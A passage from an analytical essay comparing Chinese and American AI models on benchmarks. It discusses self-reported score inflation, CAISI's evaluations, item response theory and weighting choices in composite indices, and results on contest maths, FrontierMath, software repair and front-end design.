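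The evidence for inflation is stronger than the evidence that both countries inflate equally. On the project's front page, SPAR gives a p-value of 0.29 for the difference between countries, while Donahue gives 0.13 on another page. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that doesn't prove there is no difference, and neither page gives a range for how large the difference might be. The 194 pairs cover only 15 well-checked benchmarks, and if many pairs share a model, they provide less independent evidence than 194 unrelated pairs would.

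A developer can report a higher score without being dishonest, because it knows which prompt and scaffold suit its model and an outside tester may not. According to SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project graded each pair by whether the model, benchmark and method matched, and gave the lowest grade to pairs whose methods clearly differed. If the average includes such pairs, part of the five points comes from differences in settings. A single language model, Gemini 3 Flash, verified the matches, and the project's own audit found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning models. The same page presents a pair only 0.2 points apart as typical, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0.

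Epoch AI found much smaller differences on GPQA-Diamond, where the setup is simple. It took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared published scores with its own runs. The five American developers' scores were on average 1.6 points higher than Epoch AI's. DeepSeek's score for R1 was 0.2 points lower, and Alibaba's for Qwen 3 was 0.4 points higher. None of the differences was significant. Two Chinese models on one test are too few to show whether Chinese developers exaggerate more, but these results give no sign that they do. The contrast with Donahue's five points suggests that much of the inflation comes from benchmarks with more settings to choose.

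If two developers inflate their self-reported scores by the same amount, comparing those scores leaves the gap in points unchanged. Comparing one developer's self-reported score with an independent score for its rival would shift the gap by about five points. Neither study can detect training on the test questions, which would raise both the self-reported and independent scores.

### The dispute over CAISI's neutrality

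CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department and is the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. It first evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025. NIST's press release, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article on the May 2026 evaluation, The Decoder wrote that CAISI probably has a political agenda. It also noted that CAISI showed a widening gap, while the gap on Artificial Analysis' index had stayed fairly steady.

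Outsiders also can't run some of CAISI's tests, including PortBench, which it built to test translating software between programming languages, and the unpublished puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which belong to the ARC Prize Foundation. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2. But the widest gap, 39 points, was on the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public, so secret questions can't account for the whole result. However, CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated its full score.

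CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick them by their results, but it could still have chosen fields in which it expected American models to lead. The list also changes between evaluations. By July, CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a benchmark on writing software attacks.

CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese models. In September 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek had become the cheaper choice on most benchmarks. In July it judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. The joint tests of Kimi K3 involved a second government, though it is a close ally of the United States.

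The best reason to believe that the gap exists is that others have found one too. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, which is close to CAISI's eight, though it covers an earlier period. CAISI is the only source for the size of the gap on PortBench. In May it said it planned to publish a detailed description of the test, which would help outsiders judge whether the tasks are fair, but they would need some of the tasks to check the scores.

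## Combining many benchmarks into one score

On the nine benchmarks in CAISI's May 2026 report, DeepSeek V4 Pro's results ranged from level with GPT-5.5 on one maths test to 39 points behind on hacking. Combining these differences into a single gap requires deciding how much each one counts. In a weighted average, the analyst chooses the weights explicitly. CAISI and Epoch AI instead use versions of item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. In IRT, the data determine only part of the weighting.

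### Weighted averages

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* groups them into four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up a quarter of the index. The weights of tests within a category differ. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change the code of open-source projects, makes up 15% of the index, and AutomationBench-AA, a test of automating office software, makes up 5%. A ten-percentage-point gain on FrontierCode therefore raises a model's index score by 1.5 points, while the same gain on AutomationBench-AA raises it by 0.5. Artificial Analysis based this difference in weight on its judgement of what matters, not on measurement.

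How a benchmark's results are scaled also affects how much it counts in the combined score. AA-Briefcase, a set of long office projects, produces an Elo rating rather than a percentage, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. The benchmark has a weight of 15%, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled that without changing the official weights.

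The measured gap also depends on whether the average weights benchmarks or fields equally, and both choices are reasonable. CAISI's nine benchmarks include three in maths, where DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 almost tie, and only one each in hacking and abstract reasoning, where they are far apart. A plain average over the nine benchmarks puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 14 points behind GPT-5.5, while an average that weights the five fields equally puts it 20 points behind.

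The same two models scored 60 and 52 on the Intelligence Index in April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By June, after Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the index, they scored 55 and 44.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the Substack writer scaling01 (2026) objected in July that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Intelligence Index, and that its weights ignored how difficult and informative each test was. scaling01 argued that the index therefore measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability, and estimated that Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier on the Intelligence Index but about five months behind on ECI.

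### Ability and difficulty together

CAISI uses the simplest form of IRT, the one-parameter model:

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ (sigma), turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and each extra unit of ability multiplies its odds of success by e, or about 2.7. This is the Elo formula again, with the task in place of the opponent and different units.

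The abilities and difficulties are unknown beforehand, so a computer adjusts them all until the predicted probabilities match the record of successes and failures as closely as possible. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. CAISI fitted its May scale to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones not among the nine in its table.

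CAISI still had to choose weights for the fit, and it weighted its five fields equally, and the benchmarks within each field equally. If every problem had counted equally instead, the 285 hacking challenges would have counted nearly ten times as much as the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME, one of the maths tests.

If every task is attempted by every AI model, the one-parameter IRT model ranks the AI models in the same order as a weighted average with the same weights, because fitted ability depends only on the weighted share of tasks an AI model solves. Unlike the average, IRT expresses ability in terms of the odds of solving a task and can handle missing scores.

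Epoch AI's version has an extra term. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives it as

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b])

where performance(m, b) is the expected score of model m on benchmark b, C_m is the model's capability (its ECI score) and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model should score 50%. The new term, α_b, is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast scores rise with capability. The table shows its effect on two benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as equally difficult, at 145.4.

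| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected score of a model at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score of a model at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A lead of 20 percentage points on WeirdML implies a much larger lead in capability than the same lead on ARC-AGI. A weighted average would treat the two leads as equal unless its weights corrected for the difference.

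Epoch AI fits the model to each benchmark's average score, whereas CAISI uses the results on individual tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, explains that many benchmarks have no task-level results to use. The current version is Bayesian, so it produces a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor the scale, so they have no margin of error, and every other model's margin applies to its position relative to them.

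Under this method, a benchmark has more influence when its slope is steep and its scores have little noise. Influence grows with the square of the slope, so if WeirdML and ARC-AGI were equally noisy, a score near 50% on ARC-AGI would count about seven times as much as a similar score on WeirdML. A benchmark has a steep slope when its results agree with those of the other benchmarks, regardless of how important it is. If a test of judgement ranked models very differently from the rest, the fit would treat most of the disagreement as noise and give the test little influence.

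ECI also depends on which benchmarks people choose to include, and Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, and that their collection probably leans towards maths and reasoning. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that every benchmark needs a score between 0 and 1, which rules out tests with Elo ratings, such as WebDev Arena, where models compete to build attractive web pages. ECI therefore leaves out an open-ended test on which a Chinese model, Kimi K3, led by a wide margin in July, as scaling01 noted.

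### Missing scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number needed to fill the table. A plain average can badly mislead when scores are missing, as CAISI's results show. Technical problems left GPT-5.4 mini without a score in abstract reasoning, which was DeepSeek V4 Pro's second-worst field. Averaging each model's scores over the fields it has gives GPT-5.4 mini 65 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 63, even though DeepSeek V4 Pro did at least as well on all eight benchmarks that both have scores for.

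IRT avoids this mistake because it estimates a model's ability only from the tasks the model attempted and accounts for their difficulty. CAISI's fit therefore puts DeepSeek V4 Pro slightly ahead. However, IRT can't determine which of two benchmarks is harder unless a chain of shared models connects them.

A model also needs enough informative scores. Epoch AI requires at least four between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end gives little information about how far the model's ability is from the test's difficulty. Artificial Analysis runs its whole set of tests on each model and sometimes publishes an estimate while a test is pending. Running the tests again after a revision takes time. When Raschka (2026) checked on 2 November, 87 models in his collection had a page on the site, but only 15 of them had a total under the version introduced six days earlier.

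IRT doesn't remove the bias that arises when scores are missing for reasons related to how well the models did. Developers can publish their models' good results and omit the bad ones, which leaves only the good ones in the fit. The Stanford AIMS Lab advises that any method of filling in missing scores should account for why they are missing. To reduce the bias, Epoch AI adds results from its own runs and from independent leaderboards, which are reported whether they are good or bad.

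Part of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% on the hacking benchmark also comes from IRT, because CAISI used the fitted IRT model to predict the results of the tasks it hadn't run. Those predictions may be accurate, but they assume that the IRT model is right, so they aren't evidence for it.

### From 460 points to a factor of 14

On CAISI's published scale, a stretched version of θ on which 400 points mean ten times the odds, GPT-5.5's lead of 460 points corresponds to

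10^(460/400) ≈ 14

times the odds of solving any given task. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds are 1 to 14, a success rate of about 7%. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, DeepSeek's model should manage 39%, and on one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, 88%. CAISI gives each score a margin of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the factor lies between about 11 and 18.

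The results on whole benchmarks look much closer than that. The last column of this table shows GPT-5.5's odds divided by DeepSeek V4 Pro's, treating each overall score as a probability.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio, GPT-5.5 to DeepSeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 5.2 |
| PortBench (translating software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 4.5 |
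| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% | 4.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 81% | 79% | 74% | 1.5 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 1.3 |

The table omits GPQA-Diamond and the maths tests because ratios are unreliable when scores are near 100%. On GPQA-Diamond, rounding the scores to whole numbers changes the ratio from 2.3 to 2.7.

Mixing easy and hard tasks makes these ratios smaller. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the tasks in the easy half of a benchmark and 10% in the hard half. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were 14 times lower on every task, it would solve 88% of the easy half and 0.8% of the hard half. The overall scores would be 54.5% and 44%, an odds ratio of only 1.5. Both models pass most of the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones, so the difference in ability changes the outcome on few tasks.

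Epoch AI's slope reflects this effect, since a benchmark whose questions vary widely in difficulty gets a shallow slope. According to the essay *A benchmark is a sensor*, varying the difficulty of the questions makes a test useful over a wider range of ability but less sensitive at any one level.

Does this account for the distance between 14 and the ratios in the table? For PortBench it could. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of roughly 400 points on CAISI's scale would reduce a ratio of 14 to 4.5, and it's easy to believe that software tools differ that much in how hard they are to translate. (PortBench gives partial credit for each hidden test passed, so its ratio is not strictly the odds of solving a task.)

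SWE-Bench Verified is harder to explain this way, because it would need a standard deviation of around 1,900 points, four times the gap between the models. Nearly every task would have to be either trivial or hopeless for both models. Some may be hopeless, since errors in a benchmark limit the highest possible score, as Ho and colleagues note. But Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6% in CAISI's July tests, so faulty tasks can make up at most about a tenth of the benchmark, and excluding a tenth of the tasks raises the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.9. It seems more likely that DeepSeek V4 Pro is better at this kind of repair than its overall score implies.

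The spread of difficulty also can't explain why a model with a lower overall score does better on some benchmarks. If each model had only one ability, the abler model would do at least as well on every benchmark, apart from chance. Claude Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's scale, but DeepSeek's model scored higher on FrontierScience and on all three maths tests. Most of these differences are small enough to be luck, but the five-point lead on OTIS-AIME (97% to 92%) is harder to dismiss, and all four differences favour DeepSeek. The spread of difficulty probably explains much of the flattening, and differences in what the models are good at explain the rest.

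CAISI could help settle this by publishing its estimated task difficulties. NIST argued in a 2026 report on statistical methods that such estimates give evaluators useful context about the models and the benchmarks. Until then, the factor of 14 is best read as a prediction about a single task of fixed difficulty. A buyer whose work resembles SWE-Bench Verified should expect a difference closer to 81% versus 74%.

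### When two abilities become one number

Two hypothetical models illustrate the problem with a single score. One is strong in maths and weak in judgement, and the other is equally good at both. All the tests are equally hard.

| | Maths tests | Judgement tests | Equal numbers of each | Three maths tests to one judgement test | One maths test to three judgement tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
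| Maths specialist | 90% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Balanced model | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The two models tie when there are equal numbers of maths and judgement tests. The maths specialist wins by ten points when there are more maths tests and loses by ten when there are more judgement tests, though neither model has changed. CAISI's form of IRT would give the same ranking in each case, because its ability estimate depends only on the share of tasks solved.

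The individual answers would show the difference, but it is lost when an analyst publishes only the total. The specialist fails easy judgement tasks while solving hard maths problems, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that this pattern is surprising under an item response model even when the total is ordinary.

A revision of the Intelligence Index also changed the gap between two OpenAI models in September 2026. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed an account that GPT-6 Astra performed about as well on the index as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) then added two tests of professional work, dropped GPQA-Diamond and changed some weights, which put Astra four points ahead.

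In CAISI's data, DeepSeek V4 Pro trails Claude Opus 4.6 across the full set of fields, but it would lead slightly on an index of maths and science alone. One remedy is to give each field its own scale, though each scale is then based on fewer tests. CAISI did this for hacking in July, fitting a separate IRT model alongside the general one.

### How closely scores follow one factor

None of this would matter much if models that are good at one thing were always good at everything else. Psychologists found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the shared part of the scores a general factor. Krakauer (2026) stresses in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the term describes correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities a person has. A general factor among AI models could therefore be strong even if every model lacked some important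 skill.

Models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any test, which raises every correlation but tells us little about how two models released in the same month compare. Epoch AI makes this point itself. This matters for measuring the gap between China and the US because the leading models on each side are usually less than a year apart, and the single factor explains less among models that close in age.

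Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted sums of scores that capture most of the variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks, as expected of a general factor. The second was only borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise. The analysis filled in many missing scores using the most similar models, which probably made the data look somewhat tidier than they are.

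Models scored high on the second component if they were good at acting as agents but weak at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. So the largest difference that a single factor didn't capture was between two American companies, rather than between Chinese and American models.

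Ho and colleagues checked how well a single capability number for each model reproduces its benchmark scores. The number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy because they come from the same scores used to fit it. The errors also varied by developer. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench.

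A general factor may reflect one underlying ability that improves everything, or it may arise because developers work on many separate abilities at the same time to meet customer demand. We can't tell from the correlations alone which is right. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at maths as a result. If the abilities are separate, a company that trained mainly on checkable tasks could improve on those tasks without improving as much elsewhere.

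These analyses can't test that directly for judgement, because few of their benchmarks measure it. A Chinese model that was weak only in judgement would get an ECI score that overstated its capability, and one that was unusually good at judgement would not score higher for it.

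## Maths and coding results: where the scores meet and where they part

A combined score averages results that can differ widely. In CAISI's July 2026 tests, GLM-5.2 was about one point behind GPT-5.5 on each of three maths tests and 36 points behind at translating software. The table lists all nine benchmarks, ordered from the smallest gap between the two models to the largest. The scores are percentages, with standard errors.

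| Benchmark | Tasks | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 contest maths problems | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 97.3 ± 1.1 |
| SMT 2025 | 58 contest maths problems | 97.8 ± 1.0 | 95.7 ± 1.3 | 98.7 ± 0.7 | 95.7 ± 1.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 contest maths problems | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 |
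| GPQA-Diamond | Multiple-choice science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.9 ± 2.0 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 79.5 ± 2.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 489 software repairs | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 |
| ExploitBench | Attacks on 41 flaws in a browser engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 38.1 ± 1.1 |
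| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 285 hacking challenges | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| PortBench | Translating programs into another language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |

On the maths and science tests, GPT-5.5's lead over GLM-5.2 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be luck. On SWE-Bench Verified the lead is slightly more than twice its standard error, and on the last three tests it is far too large to be luck.

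The size of the gap also depends on which American model is used for comparison. Opus 4.8 scores six points higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 17 points lower on PortBench. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.8 instead of GPT-5.5 would double the gap on SWE-Bench Verified and roughly halve it on PortBench.

### Contest maths has run out of room

The three maths tests use problems from competitions for strong secondary-school students. PUMaC is Princeton's contest, SMT is Stanford's, and OTIS-AIME is a practice version of a national exam. Each problem has one right answer (on OTIS-AIME, a whole number from 0 to 999), and a model gets no credit for partial progress.

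These tests are close to saturation, where top models score too high for a benchmark to separate them. OTIS-AIME has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so 97% and 100% are about one problem apart. GLM-5.2's 98.6% can't come from a single run, because 29 right answers make 96.7% and 30 make 100%. CAISI's scores and error bars are consistent with seven runs of the test, or 210 answers per model, with three wrong for GLM-5.2, six for DeepSeek V4 Pro and none for GPT-5.5. If GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were equally good, the same model would still make all three mistakes about one time in four.

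Even the small error bars are probably too optimistic. Running the test again evens out the luck in each run, but not the luck in which 30 problems the test happens to contain. For one run of 30 problems, the standard error of a 97% score is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 30) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

A model that could solve 97% of such problems would get a perfect score on a set of 30 about 40% of the time. A test would need about 2,000 problems to distinguish a model with a true solve rate of 97% from one with a true rate of 98%.

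Two models can also differ greatly in ability when both score close to 100%. On CAISI's overall scale, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's model scored 97.1% on OTIS-AIME, and multiplying its odds by 14 would raise that to 99.8%, or less than one expected mistake in 210 answers. GPT-5.5's perfect score is therefore consistent with a fourteenfold advantage, but also with a much smaller one.

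The ranking of models means little when their scores are all near the maximum. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the lowest SMT score of the five models CAISI listed (95.0%), but it beat GLM-5.2 by 38 points on PortBench.

OTIS-AIME still separated models well in 2025. In CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 scored 91.9%, Kimi K2 Thinking 84.3%, DeepSeek V3.1 77.6% and the original R1 58.3%. The best American model then led the best Chinese one by 7.6 points, compared with 1.4 in July 2026. Chinese models improved a great deal, but because the maximum score is 100%, no rival could lead GLM-5.2 by more than 1.4 points once it reached 98.6%.

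### FrontierMath

The gap reappears on harder maths. FrontierMath is a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem would take a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest would take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model can run Python code as it works and must submit a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer gets one point and anything else gets zero, including failing to answer within the limit of one million tokens. Tiers 1 to 3 have 295 problems and Tier 4, the hardest, has 43. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the problems and scores models on the rest.

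In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 of FrontierMath and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4. In July, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 had scored about 39% on Tier 4. These Tier 4 percentages correspond to 36 of the 41 unpublished problems solved by Fable 5, 31 by GPT-5.5 and 16 by Kimi K3. Poor hosting can lower a Chinese model's score on a private test, but to explain the gap to Fable 5, it would have had to make Kimi K3 miss about 20 problems.

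The evidence is thinner on whether the lag in months is also longer on FrontierMath than on contest maths. Aigazine, writing about results up to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), put Chinese models seven months behind on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3. The lag on contest maths at about that time varied by contest. Kimi K2 Thinking narrowly beat GPT-5 on SMT, by 93.1% to 91.8%, three months after GPT-5's release. On OTIS-AIME, the first Chinese model in CAISI's reports to beat GPT-5's score was DeepSeek V4 Pro, released more than eight months after GPT-5. CAISI tests few models, so another Chinese model may have beaten that score sooner.

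On Tier 4, the lag was at least three months in July 2026, because GPT-5.5 had come out in April with almost twice Kimi K3's score. Kimi K3 trailed Fable 5 by 49 points, but American models improved so quickly on these problems that a lag of a few months could mean a gap of half the test. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 was still below 10% in early 2026. The leading models are also running out of Tier 4 problems, since Fable 5 had only five of the 41 left to solve.

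Chinese models have improved quickly as well. In the earlier results Aigazine reported, DeepSeek V3.2 was the only Chinese open-weight model to solve any Tier 4 problem, and it solved one of 48. That score isn't strictly comparable with Kimi K3's, because Epoch AI has since corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A model loses a point to a wrong official answer only if it solves the problem correctly, so the old version probably understated the strongest models' ability.

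OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it, which raises a question of fairness. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 original unpublished problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Over two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five that were held back. It solved 25% of the held-back problems and 11% of the ones OpenAI had, the reverse of what we'd expect if access had helped. Eight problems are too few to settle the matter, but a model from Anthropic, not OpenAI, had the highest score in June.

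### The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad offers good evidence that Chinese systems can solve problems they haven't seen before. Contestants write full proofs for six new problems over two days, and graders mark each proof out of seven. In July 2026, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social media app RedNote, both announced scores of 100%. In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu said no language model had previously achieved a perfect score under the Olympiad's official judging process. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reports that only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well.

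Contestants sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, according to Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026), and both companies announced their scores the same month, so the problems can't have been among the old contest questions in models' training data. Graders marked the proofs, so a correct final answer wasn't enough. The scores count against the idea that Chinese systems do well at maths only when they have practised the questions or when a program checks the result.

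A year earlier, the best published AI scores fell short of full marks. Dawn reported that Google's system solved five of the six problems in 2025, earning 35 of the 42 points. But the 2026 result doesn't put China ahead of the US, because Huawei and Xiaohongshu were only the first companies to announce scores. Two systems with perfect scores on the six problems may also still differ in ability, as with perfect scores on OTIS-AIME.

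Chinese systems got full marks at the Olympiad in the same month that Kimi K3 failed most of Tier 4. Olympiad problems require ingenuity but little knowledge beyond school, while Tier 4 draws on research mathematics, so Chinese models may be further behind in advanced knowledge than in handling unfamiliar problems. This is only a guess, because the two results come from different companies, and a system entered in a contest may use far more computing power than the one the company sells.

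### Short repairs and whole programs

SWE-Bench Verified tests models on short code repairs. The model gets the code of a public software project, such as the website toolkit Django, and a description of a fault. It edits the code to fix the fault, and CAISI reports the share of the relevant tests that the edited code passes.

Chinese models have improved on this benchmark but haven't caught up. In the December 2025 report, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 56.2%, 10.5 points behind the best American model listed, Opus 4. The real gap at the time was probably wider, because Opus 4 was already several months old and CAISI didn't include its successors. In July 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3%, 11.8 points behind Opus 4.8.

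PortBench tests whether an agent can rewrite a working command-line tool in a different programming language. Hidden tests check whether the new version behaves like the old one, and the agent gets credit for each test it passes. A repair may need only a few changed lines, but a port requires the agent to understand and rebuild everything the tool does.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI disagreed because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, significantly below the 60% that the older Opus 4.6 had reached in May. GLM-5.2 also did no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out almost two months earlier.

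Other tests of long projects don't support the explanation that Chinese models are weak at such work. PostTrainBench has an agent train four language models, then measures how well they do on seven benchmarks. GLM-5.2 came first with 34.3%, ahead of Opus 4.8 with 34.1% and Fable 5 with 30.7%, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. The 0.2-point lead over Opus 4.8 is effectively a tie, but the test wasn't too easy, since all three models scored far below full marks.

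Newer models also score close to each other on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which checks each of its command-line tasks with strict tests. In Moonshot's October figures, published by IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2%. On BenchCAD, where a model writes code to rebuild a three-dimensional object from pictures of it, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 92.7% and Opus 5.5 scored 96.2%. The gap is only 3.5 points, but Kimi lost nearly twice as many points as Opus. Both sets of results call for caution because Moonshot chose which ones to publish.

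An independent comparison also found Chinese models catching up fairly quickly on long tasks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) averages four agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, a test of long coding tasks. On this average, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable for their daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks, especially public ones, as a guide to real work.

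Unlike these tests, PortBench is secret as well as long, but the wide gap on CAISI's public hacking benchmark suggests that secrecy doesn't fully explain the difference. CAISI's plain scaffold and token limit may also have contributed. Running GLM-5.2 on PortBench with a higher token limit and Z.ai's preferred scaffold would show how much of the 36-point gap comes from the setup.

### Front-end design

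Chinese models have had their clearest coding success in front-end design, which covers the parts of a website or app that people see and use. Code Arena ranks models by users' votes on pairs of web pages. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists GLM-5.2 in second place with 1,593 points, behind Fable 5 with 1,654. In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. Under the Elo formula, voters comparing those two would choose Kimi K3's page about 57% of the time.

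A second Chinese company, Alibaba, soon took the lead in the front-end ranking. It unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 2 August, as *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports, and an updated version entered the ranking in first place a month later. IT之家 reported that result on 2 September, along with Arena's general ranking for the same week, in which Anthropic held the top seven places and the highest-ranked Chinese model, a version of Kimi K3, was tenth. Success with web pages evidently didn't carry over to everything else voters ask for.

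The front-end results fit poorly with the hypothesis that Chinese models do best where a program can check the answer. Of the coding tests here, the front-end test depends most on taste, and Chinese models have led on it by the widest margin. A program can test whether a button works, but it can't easily assess whether a page is attractive or pleasant to use.

### Three explanations for a near-tie

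Two models may get almost the same score because they are equally capable, because the test is too easy to separate them, or because one model was trained on the questions or close copies of them. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence beyond the scores.

The contest maths tests are too easy to show whether the models are equal, because both score near the maximum and only a handful of answers separate them. Harder problems of the same kind would show this, and results on FrontierMath suggest that the models are not equal, at least in research-level maths. The near-tie on PostTrainBench needs a different explanation, because no model scored above 35%.

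Models can tie because they saw the questions in training, even if their scores are below the maximum. PUMaC 2024, SMT 2025 and OTIS-AIME 2025 are all public and at least several months older than the models CAISI tested in July 2026, so both American and Chinese developers could have trained on them. New or secret questions are the best check. *How far behind are open models?* found that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Prior exposure to the questions is not a plausible explanation for the 2026 Olympiad results.

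Equal scores most likely reflect equal skill when the questions are new and numerous and both models are well short of full marks. Code Arena comes closest to meeting these conditions. Users write their own requests, the ratings have no maximum, and a model must win over many voters to reach the top. The rankings from July to September are therefore good evidence that the best Chinese models had at least equalled the American ones at front-end design, as far as voters can judge a web page by using it for a few minutes.

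## Public tests, private tests and tests chosen by the developer

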